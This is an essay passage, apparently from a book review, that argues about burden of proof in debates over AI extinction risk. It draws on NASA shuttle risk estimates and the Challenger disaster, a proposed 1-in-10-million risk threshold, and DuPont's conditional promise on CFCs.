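Rival forecasts are valuable because they can also be proved wrong. Price recalls that managers at NASA put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working. One manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" He objected to the delay without addressing the seals, which failed the next day, killing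 seven people.

By the same rule, Price thinks critics should bear the heavier burden of proof. He suggests, very crudely, that AI should carry no more risk of wiping us out than a commercial flight has of a serious accident, about 1 in 10 million. Price is right about critics who want everyone to ignore a danger completely, but a critic who says only that a danger is less likely than campaigners claim should need ordinary evidence. Few safety arguments could meet Price's standard. In the example from Ord and colleagues, even a report that finds a risk of one in a billion leaves a real risk of about one in a million, ten times Price's limit.

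Critics of a warning rarely say what evidence would change their minds. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, did in 1975. It disputed the ozone warning but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health. It announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, nearly three years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The promise left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable, and a stated percentage of ozone loss would have been harder to dispute.
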